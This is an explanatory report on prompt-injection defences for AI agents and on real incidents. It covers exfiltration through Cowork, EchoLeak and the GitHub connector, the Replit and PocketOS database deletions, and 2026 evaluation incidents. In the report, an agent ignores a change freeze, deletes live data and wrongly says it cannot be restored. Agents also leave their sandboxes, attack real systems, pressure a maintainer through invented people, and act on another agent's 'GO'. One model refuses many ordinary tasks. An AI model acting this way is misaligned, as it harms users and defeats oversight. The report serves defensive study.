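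Under this rule, the triage agent could read private code and then comment in the private repository, if the firm counted that as internal. But after reading the code it could no longer download a package, because even the name of the requested package could carry data out. It would have to install everything before it knew what the code required. Tallam allows for softer responses, such as pausing or asking a person. The software makes these decisions in microseconds, but Tallam has not yet tested the full design on a live agent benchmark.

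### Who writes the rules

Labels and policies protect data only if they are correct. In the FIDES tests, Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it. This gave them a clear baseline, but a firm can't know in advance where attackers will write. Some labels can be inferred automatically, though imperfectly. For example, they treated an email's sender and recipients as its permitted readers, even though someone may have shared it more widely.

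Progent has a model write the rules. The rules the model wrote from the user's request alone reduced attack success from 39.9% to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the rules and every expansion of them, the rate fell to zero, although Shi and colleagues assumed a reviewer with strong security awareness. A model can write narrow rules when the request is specific, but a request to deal with whatever bug reports arrive gives it less information for doing so.

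### Plans that depend on what the agent reads

An agent can't always plan its actions before reading. If the user asks it to pay a bill, for example, the details are in the bill. Costa and colleagues classify about a fifth of AgentDojo's tasks as requiring the agent to choose its actions based on what it finds. The share is 5% for workspace tasks but more than 40% for banking and Slack tasks.

Each design offers a partial solution that lets outside text have some influence on the agent, which an attacker can exploit. CaMeL's program can include branches, so outside text can determine which planned step runs next. FIDES can use short answers from a quarantined model, Prudentia can request an endorsement, and Progent can request more permissions.

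AgentDojo may understate the problem. *StepGuard* (2026) describes a newer benchmark, AgentDyn, with longer tasks in settings such as shopping and GitHub, where some instructions from third parties are helpful. The triage agent also relies on instructions from strangers, because it usually has to follow a customer's steps for reproducing a fault in order to do its job.

### Harm within the rules

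These defences are weakest when the attacker needs no additional permission. Shi and colleagues exclude such attacks from Progent's scope, and removed two AgentDojo tasks in which planted text leads the agent to book a different hotel. They argue that an attacker who controls the hotel's description could just change it, and that a person would be fooled too. This is a fair reason not to blame Progent for these attacks, but they still harm the user, whose agent books the wrong hotel.

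FIDES's score of zero depends on what counts as a successful attack. AgentDojo's automatic check recorded three successful attacks against FIDES with its rules on. Costa and colleagues reviewed the recorded successes by hand and decided that none of the three was real. The cases they excluded across their tests included messages that the policy allowed and altered text that didn't change the agent's actions. Their result shows that no attack broke the rules, but not that no user would have been harmed.

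Label checks can also miss information that an agent reveals through its choices. If an agent contacts one service when a secret value is high and another when it is low, an observer can learn about the secret without seeing it. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) describes an agent that leaks information this way even though all its calls pass the label check. Costa and colleagues acknowledge this weakness but consider noninterference, which would prevent such leaks, too restrictive for useful agents.

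The best reply to these objections is that the remaining harm is much smaller. An attacker who could once have used any of the agent's tools is now limited to what a particular task allows. The protection depends on the task, and an agent that is allowed to send money can still do a lot of damage within its rules.

### Defences inside the model

Model developers also train models to ignore planted instructions, which can work well alongside outside controls. In Progent's AgentDojo tests, attacks succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4 in 6.8% of cases without Progent and 0.5% with it. In *INFUSE*, the only added defence that measurably improved security was one inside the model.

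In May 2026, Anthropic reported results for Claude Opus 4.7 on a prompt injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. Attacks succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and about 5–6% of the time after 100 adaptive attempts, in which the attacker can learn from earlier failures. If the attempts were independent and each had a 0.1% chance, the chance of at least one success would be

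1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%.

The attempts aren't independent, because they target the same model in the same scenario, and some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Suppose one scenario in 20 gives the attacker a 2% chance per attempt, and the rest give none. The average chance on a single attempt is still 0.1%, but after 100 attempts the attacker succeeds in only about 4.3% of scenarios, because no number of attempts will succeed in the other 19. Learning from failures raises the success rate by making later attempts more likely to work. The reported rate is below the 9.5% expected from independent attempts, which suggests that the differences between scenarios had a larger effect here than learning did.

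For a firm, the attack success rate after many attempts is usually more relevant, because an outsider can send the triage agent a hundred bug reports with almost no effort and needs only one to work.

Newer models score even better on fixed attacks. In October 2026, Peters-Gill and colleagues reported that attacks on agents without CaMeL succeeded in 36.1% of cases with GPT-4.1, 1.5% with Claude Fable 5 and none of the 949 cases with GPT-5.5. They warned against treating the GPT-5.5 result as immunity, because large-scale tests with adaptive attackers had found successful attacks against every frontier model tested. Fable 5 also refused 52 of the 97 ordinary tasks when there was no attack, possibly because it associated the test with prompt injection. Such caution might also lower its attack rate, but it leaves many of the user's ordinary tasks undone.

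### A harmful instruction from the user

All these defences treat the user's instructions as trustworthy. In February 2026, during an internal security exercise at Anthropic, a researcher sent an employee a prompt to run in Claude Code. It looked like routine setup instructions, but one step was to read the employee's cloud login credentials and send them to an outside server. The employee ran it. Anthropic repeated the prompt 25 times, and Claude sent the credentials out in 24 runs.

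The result shows that a model can reliably carry out a harmful instruction when the instruction appears to be what the user wants. It is weak evidence of how often employees fall for such messages, because it comes from repeating one prompt. Anthropic's model-level defences are designed to detect actions that conflict with the user's intent, and there was no such conflict here. Anthropic observes that a human contractor given the same instructions would also have followed them.

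CaMeL and Progent would probably have had the same difficulty, because CaMeL's planner would have included the sending step in its plan and Progent's model would have written rules that allowed it. A strict confidentiality label on the credentials might have blocked the transfer, but only as another limit on where data can go.

Anthropic concluded that only limits on the agent's environment would have worked. A file rule could have stopped the agent from reading the credentials, and an egress rule could have blocked its connection to the outside server, however reasonable the instruction looked. The user must also be unable to lift the limit on request, because an employee persuaded to run the prompt might also have approved the connection.

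### Fixed and adaptive attacks

A benchmark can show whether a defence works as built on a particular set of tasks, and how much useful work it prevents. It can also reveal mistakes that are hard to spot in a design document, such as letting planted text pass between agents that CaMeL protected individually. But it can't measure how often attacks will succeed in practice, because real attackers choose their targets and change their methods. Even a perfect score is imprecise. For each model tested with multi-CaMeL, zero successful attacks in 949 cases is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.4%.

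Testing a defence only against fixed attacks makes it look better than it is, because a developer can block the exact wording in the test without making the agent any harder to attack with different wording. Debenedetti and colleagues warned about this when they introduced AgentDojo, and designed it so that researchers could add attacks aimed at a particular defence. Kolluri and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which adaptive attackers defeated one combination of model training methods every time and bypassed 12 other defences of this kind with similar ease.

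Defences that enforce fixed rules hold up better against newly worded attacks, because their checks don't depend on recognising an attack. Shi and colleagues tried three kinds of adaptive attack on Progent, including some aimed at the model that updates its rules, and attack success rose only slightly. But Progent's designers devised these attacks themselves, and outsiders with more time might find others. A firm running such a test on its triage agent would learn little unless it counted a false label as a success for the attacker and let the attacker revise the bug report after each failure.

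## Incidents in deployed agent products

AgentDojo's accounts are simulated, but since 2025 people have also reported failures in publicly available agent products. The best-documented leaks involved Claude Cowork, Microsoft 365 Copilot and a connector for GitHub. Security researchers demonstrated all three and did not report any thefts from real customers. Two agents deleted live databases, one in 2025 and one in 2026, but both owners later recovered their data.

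### Files sent to another customer's account

Claude Cowork runs code in a virtual machine that contains the folders its user has shared but not the user's credentials. When Anthropic launched it in January 2026, an egress proxy checked each request's destination against an allowlist and blocked almost every other domain. The allowlist included Anthropic's API because Cowork can't work without it.

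*Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, published by the security firm PromptArmor two days after Cowork launched, describes a demonstration in which a user shared a folder of confidential property records and gave Cowork a document containing hidden instructions and a key to a stranger's Anthropic account. Cowork followed the instructions without needing anyone's approval and uploaded a loan estimate to that account, where the researchers could open it. The estimate included financial figures and partial social security numbers. Willison (2026) pointed out on 14 January, in a post with the same title, that Cowork's allowlist was meant to prevent this kind of leak.

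The proxy checked the request's destination but not whose account would receive the file. Anthropic later wrote, "The sandbox worked perfectly, and yet the data was exfiltrated." Keeping the user's credentials outside the virtual machine did not prevent the upload because it used someone else's key.

The security researcher Johann Rehberger had already found the same flaw in the Claude chat product and reported it to Anthropic on 25 October 2025, according to *Claude Pirate*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red. Anthropic closed the report within an hour as a model safety issue outside the scope of its reporting programme. Five days later it confirmed that such flaws were in scope and that it should not have closed the report. The classification matters because a model safety issue calls for better training, whereas Rehberger was reporting a gap in the network rules. He suggested allowing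 the sandbox to communicate only with the logged-in user's account.

The flaw was still open when Cowork launched. Anthropic advised users to keep sensitive files away from Cowork and watch for suspicious actions, which PromptArmor considered unfair to those without technical training. After the disclosure, Anthropic acknowledged the risk and said it was updating the virtual machine, according to TechNadu's *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection*.

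The fix closely resembles Rehberger's suggestion. A second proxy, inside the virtual machine, intercepts traffic to Anthropic's API and passes only requests that carry the session's own token, so it rejects a key that arrived in a planted file. It also blocks requests that would make the API fetch material from elsewhere. Anthropic put this proxy in the virtual machine because its servers can't distinguish Cowork requests from those of any other customer.

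Anthropic says that defences in the model couldn't have helped in this case, or in its February 2026 exercise in which an employee ran a harmful prompt, because there was nothing unusual for them to detect. This is more convincing for the exercise, where the instruction came from the user. Rehberger reports that Claude refused many of his attempts as suspicious. PromptArmor ran its main demonstration on Claude Haiku, but also got the more resistant Opus 4.5 to leak customer records in a separate test. The models evidently stopped some attempts, but an attacker can keep trying.

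### An allowed domain grants every function behind it

This disclosure led Anthropic to treat an allowlist as granting capabilities instead of filtering destinations. Cowork needed Anthropic's API to run the model, but allowing the API's domain also allowed file uploads to any customer's account.

A hostname is a very broad permission by the standards of Miller and colleagues, because it can cover millions of accounts and every operation that each account permits. The number of domains on an allowlist is therefore a poor measure of how much access it grants. Developers also need to know what a caller could do at each domain, including with an account that isn't the user's.

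The repair was easier for Anthropic than it would be for most firms because Anthropic issues the session tokens and runs the API, so it could write a precise rule for that domain. The default list for Claude's chat product also included GitHub and several package registries, and Rehberger thought some of them might permit similar leaks. A rule about Anthropic's tokens doesn't prevent leaks through those domains. A firm that uses someone else's code host would need a broker that sends only the firm's own token and rejects any other.

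### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their organisation's data. It could search an employee's mailbox, stored files, internal sites and chat history, according to *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025). Researchers at Aim Security showed that an email from outside the organisation could make Copilot leak whatever private data it had gathered to answer a question, even though outsiders couldn't use Copilot and Copilot couldn't send email by itself. The employee didn't have to open the email or click anything.

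Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, describe three controls that should have prevented this. Each relied on an assumption that turned out to be false:

| Control | What it checked | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier for incoming text | Whether the text looked like an attempt to instruct an AI | Instructions that looked like ordinary business correspondence |
| Filter on Copilot's answers | Whether an answer contained links to outside sites | Links in a format the filter didn't recognise |
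| Content Security Policy | Whether the page was loading images from an approved domain | An approved Microsoft service that could pass the request on to another server |

The policy failed for much the same reason as Cowork's allowlist and many of the web policies that Weichselbaum and colleagues studied. The employee's browser, not the agent, sent the data to the outside server while displaying the agent's answer. A sandbox around the agent would not have covered the browser, so developers also need egress rules for any program that displays an agent's output.

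Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) reports that the repair took five months. Microsoft attempted a fix in April but found related problems in May. It made the final changes on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Reddy and Gujral say that Copilot now removes some links and images from outside messages, and that Microsoft reportedly lets organisations keep outside messages away from Copilot in some situations. Keeping those messages away restores a clear boundary, but an employee may well want Copilot to summarise a customer's email.

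Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first "real-world" exploit of its kind because it worked on a product in use, but Microsoft said the flaw had affected no customers, and Aim knew of no affected customers either. According to Ravia, the researchers knew of no administrator setting that would have prevented the leak. Organisations that buy an agent as a service depend on the vendor to prevent this kind of leak.

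Data leaks remained possible after one route was fixed. In May 2026, Willison wrote about another Microsoft agent that could leak data through images in its messages when a user opened the messages.

### The GitHub connector

*GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) demonstrates an attack through GitHub's tool server, which lets an agent work with a user's repositories. Invariant Labs, a security company, connected the server to Claude Desktop using an account with made-up repositories, one public and several private. Anyone could file a report in the public repository. When the user asked the agent to look at the open reports, one of them led it to read the private repositories and publish what it found in the public one, including the user's salary and plans to move abroad.

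GitHub checked that the account had permission for each operation, which it did. Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call by default, but Invariant Labs says many users choose "Always Allow" and stop checking. Even an attentive user might have approved these calls, since reading one's own repository and proposing a change to another are both ordinary actions. The harm came from combining the two, and neither the permission check nor the confirmation prompt tracked whether data from the first repository was going into the second.

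Invariant Labs found no fault in the connector's code and concluded that GitHub couldn't solve the problem alone. It recommended limiting the agent to one repository per session. Deterministic code can enforce this limit without having to detect malicious reports, but the limit prevents tasks that need two repositories. Invariant Labs sells software that enforces such rules, though the case for the limit doesn't depend on its product.

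GitHub has since added several protections:

- In August, GitHub (2025) said the connector would scan data going to and from public repositories for credentials. This would catch a leaked API key but probably not a salary.
- In December, GitHub (2025) began removing hidden text from reports by default. Instructions in plain view remain.
- An optional "lockdown mode", also new in December, hides contributions to public repositories from people who don't have permission to change the code. In this demonstration it would have hidden the malicious report.
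- Users can now enable individual tools. An agent with only reading tools could not have published anything.

Lockdown mode would be useless for an agent that triages strangers' bug reports, because it hides the reports the agent is supposed to read. It also doesn't filter reports in private repositories.

GitLost, a leak that Noma Security named and demonstrated in July 2026, followed the same pattern. It affected Agentic Workflows, GitHub's feature for automating repository tasks with an agent. According to SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026), an outsider could trigger the leak by posting a single report in a public repository.

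Accounts differ on how much the product is to blame. The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reports the researchers' view that no change to the code can fix the problem. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) stresses that the workflow had been set up badly. Both can be true, since GitHub may have no reliable way to stop a model from following planted text, but the organisation could have denied the agent access to private repositories.

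### Two deleted databases

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing Replit, a service whose agent builds and runs software from a user's descriptions. The agent could change both the program under development and the live database. Lemkin had declared a freeze on all changes and told the agent not to proceed without human approval. The agent deleted the live data anyway, including records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025).

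The freeze was an instruction to the model, and no software enforced it. The agent had permission to change the database, so the database carried out its command. The agent then told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data, but he recovered it himself. It also said that it had "panicked", and many reports repeated this. A model generates explanations of its actions the same way it generates its other text, and this agent had just been wrong about whether the data could be restored, so its account is poor evidence of the cause.

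Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable. He promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation, NDTV reported, and said Replit's backups allowed a one-click restore. He also announced separate databases for development and live use, and a mode in which the agent can plan but not act.

Replit's current documentation describes a much stronger boundary. The agent works on a development database and can't modify the live one, which it reads through a read-only copy. Changes to the structure of the development database reach the live one only when the user publishes a new version, and Replit first warns of changes that could remove data. A user can still approve a bad change. For example, someone who renames a column and doesn't confirm the rename when asked will lose that column's data.

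A similar deletion happened in April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. Its founder reported that an agent in the code editor Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, used a single request to delete the company's live database and the backups stored with it. The disruption lasted about 30 hours (Crane, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*).

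PocketOS stored its data with Railway, a hosting company. Abdelwahab says in Railway's account that the agent found an access token on the user's computer and used it to delete the storage volume. Railway's API checked that the token was valid and treated the request like any other. Crane says he created the token to manage web domains and that the API required no confirmation. The backups were in the same volume as the database, and the most recent separate copy was three months old.

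Railway's website already allowed 48 hours to undo such a deletion, but its API deleted data immediately. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to the API, Tom's Hardware reports. Railway also recovered the data, and Crane confirmed this, according to *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026).

### Write permission, backups and confirmation

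Egress rules don't prevent harm inside a service the agent is allowed to use, because a command to erase a database goes to the same address as a command to read it. In the Replit incident, no data left Replit, and a complete record of outgoing traffic would have shown nothing wrong.

PocketOS is a partial exception. If the agent's task didn't involve Railway, an allowlist without Railway's API would have blocked the request. A file rule that hid the token would have prevented it too. But if the agent had been managing the company's domains, it would have needed both the token and access to the API, and neither rule could have helped.

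Separate write permission would have stopped both deletions. Replit's agent could have studied the live data through a read-only login, and a token that covered only domains could not have deleted a storage volume. Anthropic says a firm can deploy an agent with read-only database access far more widely than one that can change live data. But a read-only login would not work for agents that have to make changes, such as one that processes refunds and has to write to the payment records.

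Backups and delayed deletion can limit the damage from a mistake to a temporary interruption, but only if the agent's credential can't delete the backups too. At PocketOS it could, and restoring the company's three-month-old copy would have lost every booking made since. If deletion had been delayed by 48 hours, PocketOS could presumably have undone it as soon as someone noticed. Backups don't help after a leak, because the recipient still has the data.

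Confirmation works only if the agent can't proceed without it. Lemkin had instructed the agent to get his approval, but it went ahead without it. A service that held each deletion until a person approved it on a separate device would have stopped both agents, provided the person read the request. Requests to delete a live database should be rare enough that people pay attention to them.

The check must also come before the action it protects against. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws in Claude Code that let a project run code before the user had agreed to trust its folder. Claude Code read the project's settings at startup, before asking the user whether to trust the folder, but now waits for the user's answer before reading them.

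### Which control would have worked

For each case, at least one fairly simple control would have prevented the reported harm, though all of them leave other kinds of harm possible:

| Case | Known harm | Control that would have stopped it | Harm still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Cowork | None known | Accepting only the session's own token at Anthropic's API | Damage to shared files, or leaks through other approved domains |
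| EchoLeak | None known | Not loading images from Copilot's answers automatically | Leaks through links an employee clicks, or misleading answers |
| GitHub connector | None known | One repository per session | False or harmful changes in that repository |
| GitLost | None known | No access to private repositories | False or harmful comments in public |
| Replit | Live records deleted, later recovered | Read-only access to the live database | Bad changes that the user approves |
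| PocketOS | About 30 hours of disruption, data later recovered | A token limited to managing domains | Wrong changes to the company's domains |

The table lists missing rules that are easy to name once someone has published the failure. Finding the next missing rule among all the functions an agent can reach is much harder. Most of these controls also limit what the agent can do inside a service, so a firm would have to write a different rule for each service it uses.

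These six cases can't show how common such failures are, because nobody has published in how many sessions Cowork, Copilot or the GitHub connector handled hostile text safely. The cases aren't a random sample either. Researchers choose popular products, journalists prefer dramatic failures, and PromptArmor, Aim, Invariant Labs and Noma all sell protection against the problems they describe. Crane and Railway each had a reason to emphasise the other's mistakes, though they agree on the main facts.

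Collections of incidents can add errors. The OECD runs a monitor that uses AI to help summarise news about AI failures. Its entry on Lemkin's case, *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), refers to "permanent data loss", although he recovered the data. Another entry, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), records "significant data loss", so anyone using these entries to count permanent losses would count two when there were none.

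All the known harm in these cases came from deletion, while the leaks are known only from demonstrations. Criminals may rarely use such leaks, or victims may rarely notice them, as Lampson's 1973 remark about leaks leaving no sign would suggest. A business notices a missing database within minutes because its work stops, but a stolen file is still in its folder and the log looks normal. False labels would be just as hard to count, because if the triage agent marked a serious fault as a duplicate, the engineers would probably assume it was an ordinary mistake and never report it as an attack.

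## Incidents during AI evaluations

In July 2026, AI agents took harmful actions against real people and organisations during a test at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that measures what advanced models can do. No outsider had planted instructions for them. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, published that August, the institute gave seven models a cybersecurity challenge to find a protected piece of data on a simulated network. It ran the challenge 122 times and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Each agent worked inside a virtual machine, and none broke out or tried to. The agents could reach outside systems without escaping because AISI had deliberately given them internet access.

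One model accounted for most of the actions:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In one of the nine Mythos 5 runs, the agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, along with accounts and files for them to reuse. Later agents found and used them, so the nine failures were not independent.

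In the most serious case, an agent proposed malicious code to a public open-source project and invented people to press the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm. But AISI acknowledges that several cases came close to causing harm, and that an alert person rather than a technical barrier prevented it.

The agent opened its own accounts for this, so an egress rule that permits a service with open registration may in effect give the agent a login there too. To prevent this, a broker would have to accept only the firm's own tokens, as with the stranger's key in Cowork.

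AISI's explanation starts with the agents' persistence in trying to finish the task. The task was hard, and in a number of runs a mistake in the prompt made it seem impossible without going beyond the intended scope. The mistake can't fully explain the behavior, because agents also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions. AISI had not told the agents to leave real people alone, and it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed this instruction.

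AISI had given agents internet access so that they could download tools, and its assumption that they would use it for that purpose proved wrong. It had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models but did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. It also had no monitoring designed to watch the runs as they happened. The activity began on 25 July. AISI's general security monitoring raised an alert on 28 July, and staff stopped every run within an hour.

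UK AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that by 1 October it had tightened internet access, added real-time monitoring and changed how it designs evaluations, and was resuming most of its testing. Internet access must now be justified for each evaluation that needs it.

### Anthropic's connected test environments

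Five days before AISI's report, Anthropic disclosed three incidents of its own. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the company's review of 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude gained unauthorised access to real systems belonging to three organisations.

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent has to break into a machine on a made-up network and retrieve a hidden secret. The prompts described Claude's environment as a simulation without internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the partner whose environment was used for the tests. Neither company knew the connection was open until the review.

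Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package to a public registry. The package stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, one of which belonged to a security company whose credentials the agent then used. An internal research model got into a third organisation's application but stopped after identifying the system as real. Neither of the two organisations Anthropic had managed to contact by the end of July had noticed the intrusion.

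Anthropic's July review, which used an AI agent to look for relevant transcripts, missed a group of them. Anthropic came across that group in August while assembling material for METR, an independent evaluation organisation, and found a fourth incident in it, from January 2026. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged transcripts, and found no further incident of similar severity. This is reassuring about the transcripts Anthropic holds, though the July review had also seemed thorough.

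In Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, the company admits that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It now asks outside evaluators who test unreleased models with reduced safeguards to follow stricter rules:

- The sandbox has no internet access by default. The only outside connection is to the model's API, and the API keys stay outside.
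- Someone verifies this configuration before every evaluation and confirms that the task has a solution.
- The prompt states what is in scope, and it phrases limits as instructions.
- A monitor watches each run and stops it if the agent leaves the permitted scope.

The rule to tell a model "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access" comes directly from the incidents. If someone has misconfigured the network, the instruction still applies, but the statement that the model has no access is false and gives it a reason to treat real systems as part of the exercise.

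### Biased reasoning and recklessness

In July, Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", where the harness is the software around the model. It based this view largely on the models' written reasoning, in which they regularly described the real internet as a simulation. Anthropic no longer held this view by September.

Its researchers had rerun Mythos 5 from various points in the transcript after editing the evidence available to it. When they made it clearer that the systems were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but acted much as before, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. When they showed separate copies of Mythos 5 individual pieces of evidence from the incident without the surrounding context, those copies were much more likely to read the evidence as coming from a real system.

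Anthropic concluded that the models' behaviour had two faults. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively in ways that justify its actions. The other was recklessness, a willingness to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task. The company also conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said.

More cases followed in October. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude running commands on a server it should have left alone, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, accessing data that required a token or a fee, and working around the limits of its own web-fetching tool. US federal, state and local agencies ran some of the websites. Anthropic rates the impact as minimal and the behaviour as much less severe than in the earlier incidents.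 Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reported that the company had cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

### OpenAI's package service and its redesign

In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test had no internet access, but they could install software from the company's internal package service. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents reached the internet through the connection that service used to download packages. They then used credentials for a purpose other than the intended one and got into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure. They also got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, and obtained limited private data there.

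OpenAI had already rebuilt the package service in early July, after agents caused it to fail, and agents regained internet access through it almost immediately. The rebuild had removed known weaknesses, but the supposedly offline sandboxes still depended on an online service.

The redesign in OpenAI's technical report bars high-risk work from indirect internet access, so a sandbox doing that work may not rely on a helper that can reach the internet for it. The software it needs presumably has to be collected in advance. OpenAI also hardens or removes shared services, so fewer programs have to be free of serious flaws.

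Two independent network layers now have to fail before such a workload can reach the outside. For example, if each layer had a 1 in 100 chance of failing and the failures were independent, both would fail 1 time in 10,000. The benefit is much smaller if one administrator account controls both layers or one mistaken setting can disable both.

The last change prevents workloads from altering their own boundaries. In July, agents gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. An administrator can usually edit any network rule stored inside the cluster, so rules that need to remain in force after such a takeover must be set and enforced from outside the cluster.

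OpenAI says in its post that the new controls aim to prevent unauthorised access even if any one workload or supporting service is compromised. In late August, it was still moving research onto them. The design suits an evaluation well because the target is simulated and the agent rarely needs anything from outside. As with the two-phase version of Codex, a firm could adopt only part of the design for the triage agent, because that agent still has to reach the code host.

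### Agents that influence one another

The cryptographer Matthew Green has raised the concern that separately sandboxed agents can influence one another through the services they share. OpenAI's incident is the clearest example so far. OpenAI had intended most of its agents to work alone, but from May they left messages for each other in the package service, which they used to share discoveries, divide up work and continue what others had started. Rebuilding the service erased the messages, but the agents soon began leaving new ones.

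The messages also changed what some agents were willing to do. One agent paused after reasoning that a planned action against Hugging Face was unauthorised. Another agent then posted a "GO", and the first treated this as authorisation and went ahead, although the second had no authority to give it. Other agents read the same messages, described the activity as unethical and took no part.

This is prompt injection in which another of the developer's own agents wrote the injected text. It also breaks the first of Lampson's rules for confinement, that a program must not keep information between calls. Each OpenAI sandbox may have been wiped after use, but the package service they shared retained data. At AISI, the shared storage was a public website, which the institute could clean up only with GitHub's help.

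Putting each agent in its own virtual machine doesn't address this. If a firm ran several triage agents this way, they would all still read and write in the same repository, and one misled agent could mislead the rest. Showing each agent only the report it is handling would reduce the risk. Treating text from other agents as untrusted would also help, but it would make it harder for the agents to divide up legitimate work. OpenAI is training its models to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents.

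### Configuration, model behaviour or both

In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, a post for the security company Sophos, McKerchar argues that OpenAI's breach was mainly a containment problem and that Anthropic's disclosure holds the same lessons. He thinks 30-year-old security fundamentals still decide the outcome. Anthropic's assessment partly supports him, since the company believes its incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

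The best evidence that the models' behaviour also mattered comes from AISI. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) went back to the point just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code. In long tasks, a model works partly from a summary of its earlier steps. The researchers added evidence to that summary that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test, then let the model continue. Another program simulated the results of the model's actions so that nothing reached the real internet. Separately, the researchers asked the model directly whether an attack would be harmful and whether it was in scope.

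After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that attacking would harm a real person and was out of scope. But it still attacked in every sample, even with all 16 edits. Five of the six other models compared also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked, they said an attack would harm real people. Better information evidently changed the models' answers more than their actions, which is hard to explain as a configuration error.

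Järviniemi and colleagues then added a section to the summary telling Mythos 5 not to attack, and it attacked in only 3 of 25 samples. The instruction made a large difference, and developers should include one, but an instruction that fails 12% of the time can't serve as a boundary. The researchers acknowledge that it might work better in the original prompt, where developers normally put such limits.

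Most of the organisations involved now blame failures of both alignment and security. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI considers its incident a failure of alignment as much as of security. Anthropic wrote in August that its incidents reflected a failure of operational security as well as the two faults in its models. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) treats alignment as an additional contributing cause, and holds that an evaluation environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

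People's decisions also contributed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that models were breaking out of their test environments. An OpenAI team had seen an agent with disallowed internet access in late May, but the leaders who dealt with the July outage did not understand its significance. OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity after a severe alert unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

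Some commentators wondered whether the incidents were a publicity stunt to show off powerful models, according to Out-Law, the news service of the law firm Pinsent Masons. The record doesn't support this well. Hugging Face announced the intrusion five days before OpenAI disclosed its part in it. AISI doesn't sell models, and GitHub confirmed that the agents in AISI's test had broken its terms of service.

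Identifying the cause of an incident matters mostly for deciding what to fix. If a test needs no internet access, proper isolation is enough, and it is far easier to verify than a model's restraint. AISI's case was different because the institute had opened the connection on purpose. An agent with valid credentials has also been given its access on purpose, so the result depends on how narrow that access is, what the service refuses, and how the model behaves.

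### Why the rates don't carry over

These incidents are a poor guide to how often agents go beyond their tasks in ordinary use. The tests ran with the developers' usual safeguards reduced or switched off, to measure what the models could do without them. OpenAI later found that running an agent with ChatGPT's normal software and instructions could reduce its tendency to compromise infrastructure in the same kind of test more than a hundredfold. Anthropic says the cyber filters on one of its released models would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth.

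The tasks also pushed the agents towards this behaviour. The agents had to break into something, and some tasks may have had no solution. The test behind the Hugging Face incident had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. A bug report that can't be reproduced might put similar pressure on a triage agent, but the agent can comment that it couldn't reproduce the bug, if its instructions make that an acceptable result.

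Published incident rates depend heavily on the test conditions. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of AISI's 43 runs, or 21%. In Anthropic's first review, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems in 6 of 141,006 runs, or about 0.004%. A firm cannot apply either percentage to its own agent, because the two reviews counted different behaviour and many of Anthropic's runs may never have had a working connection.

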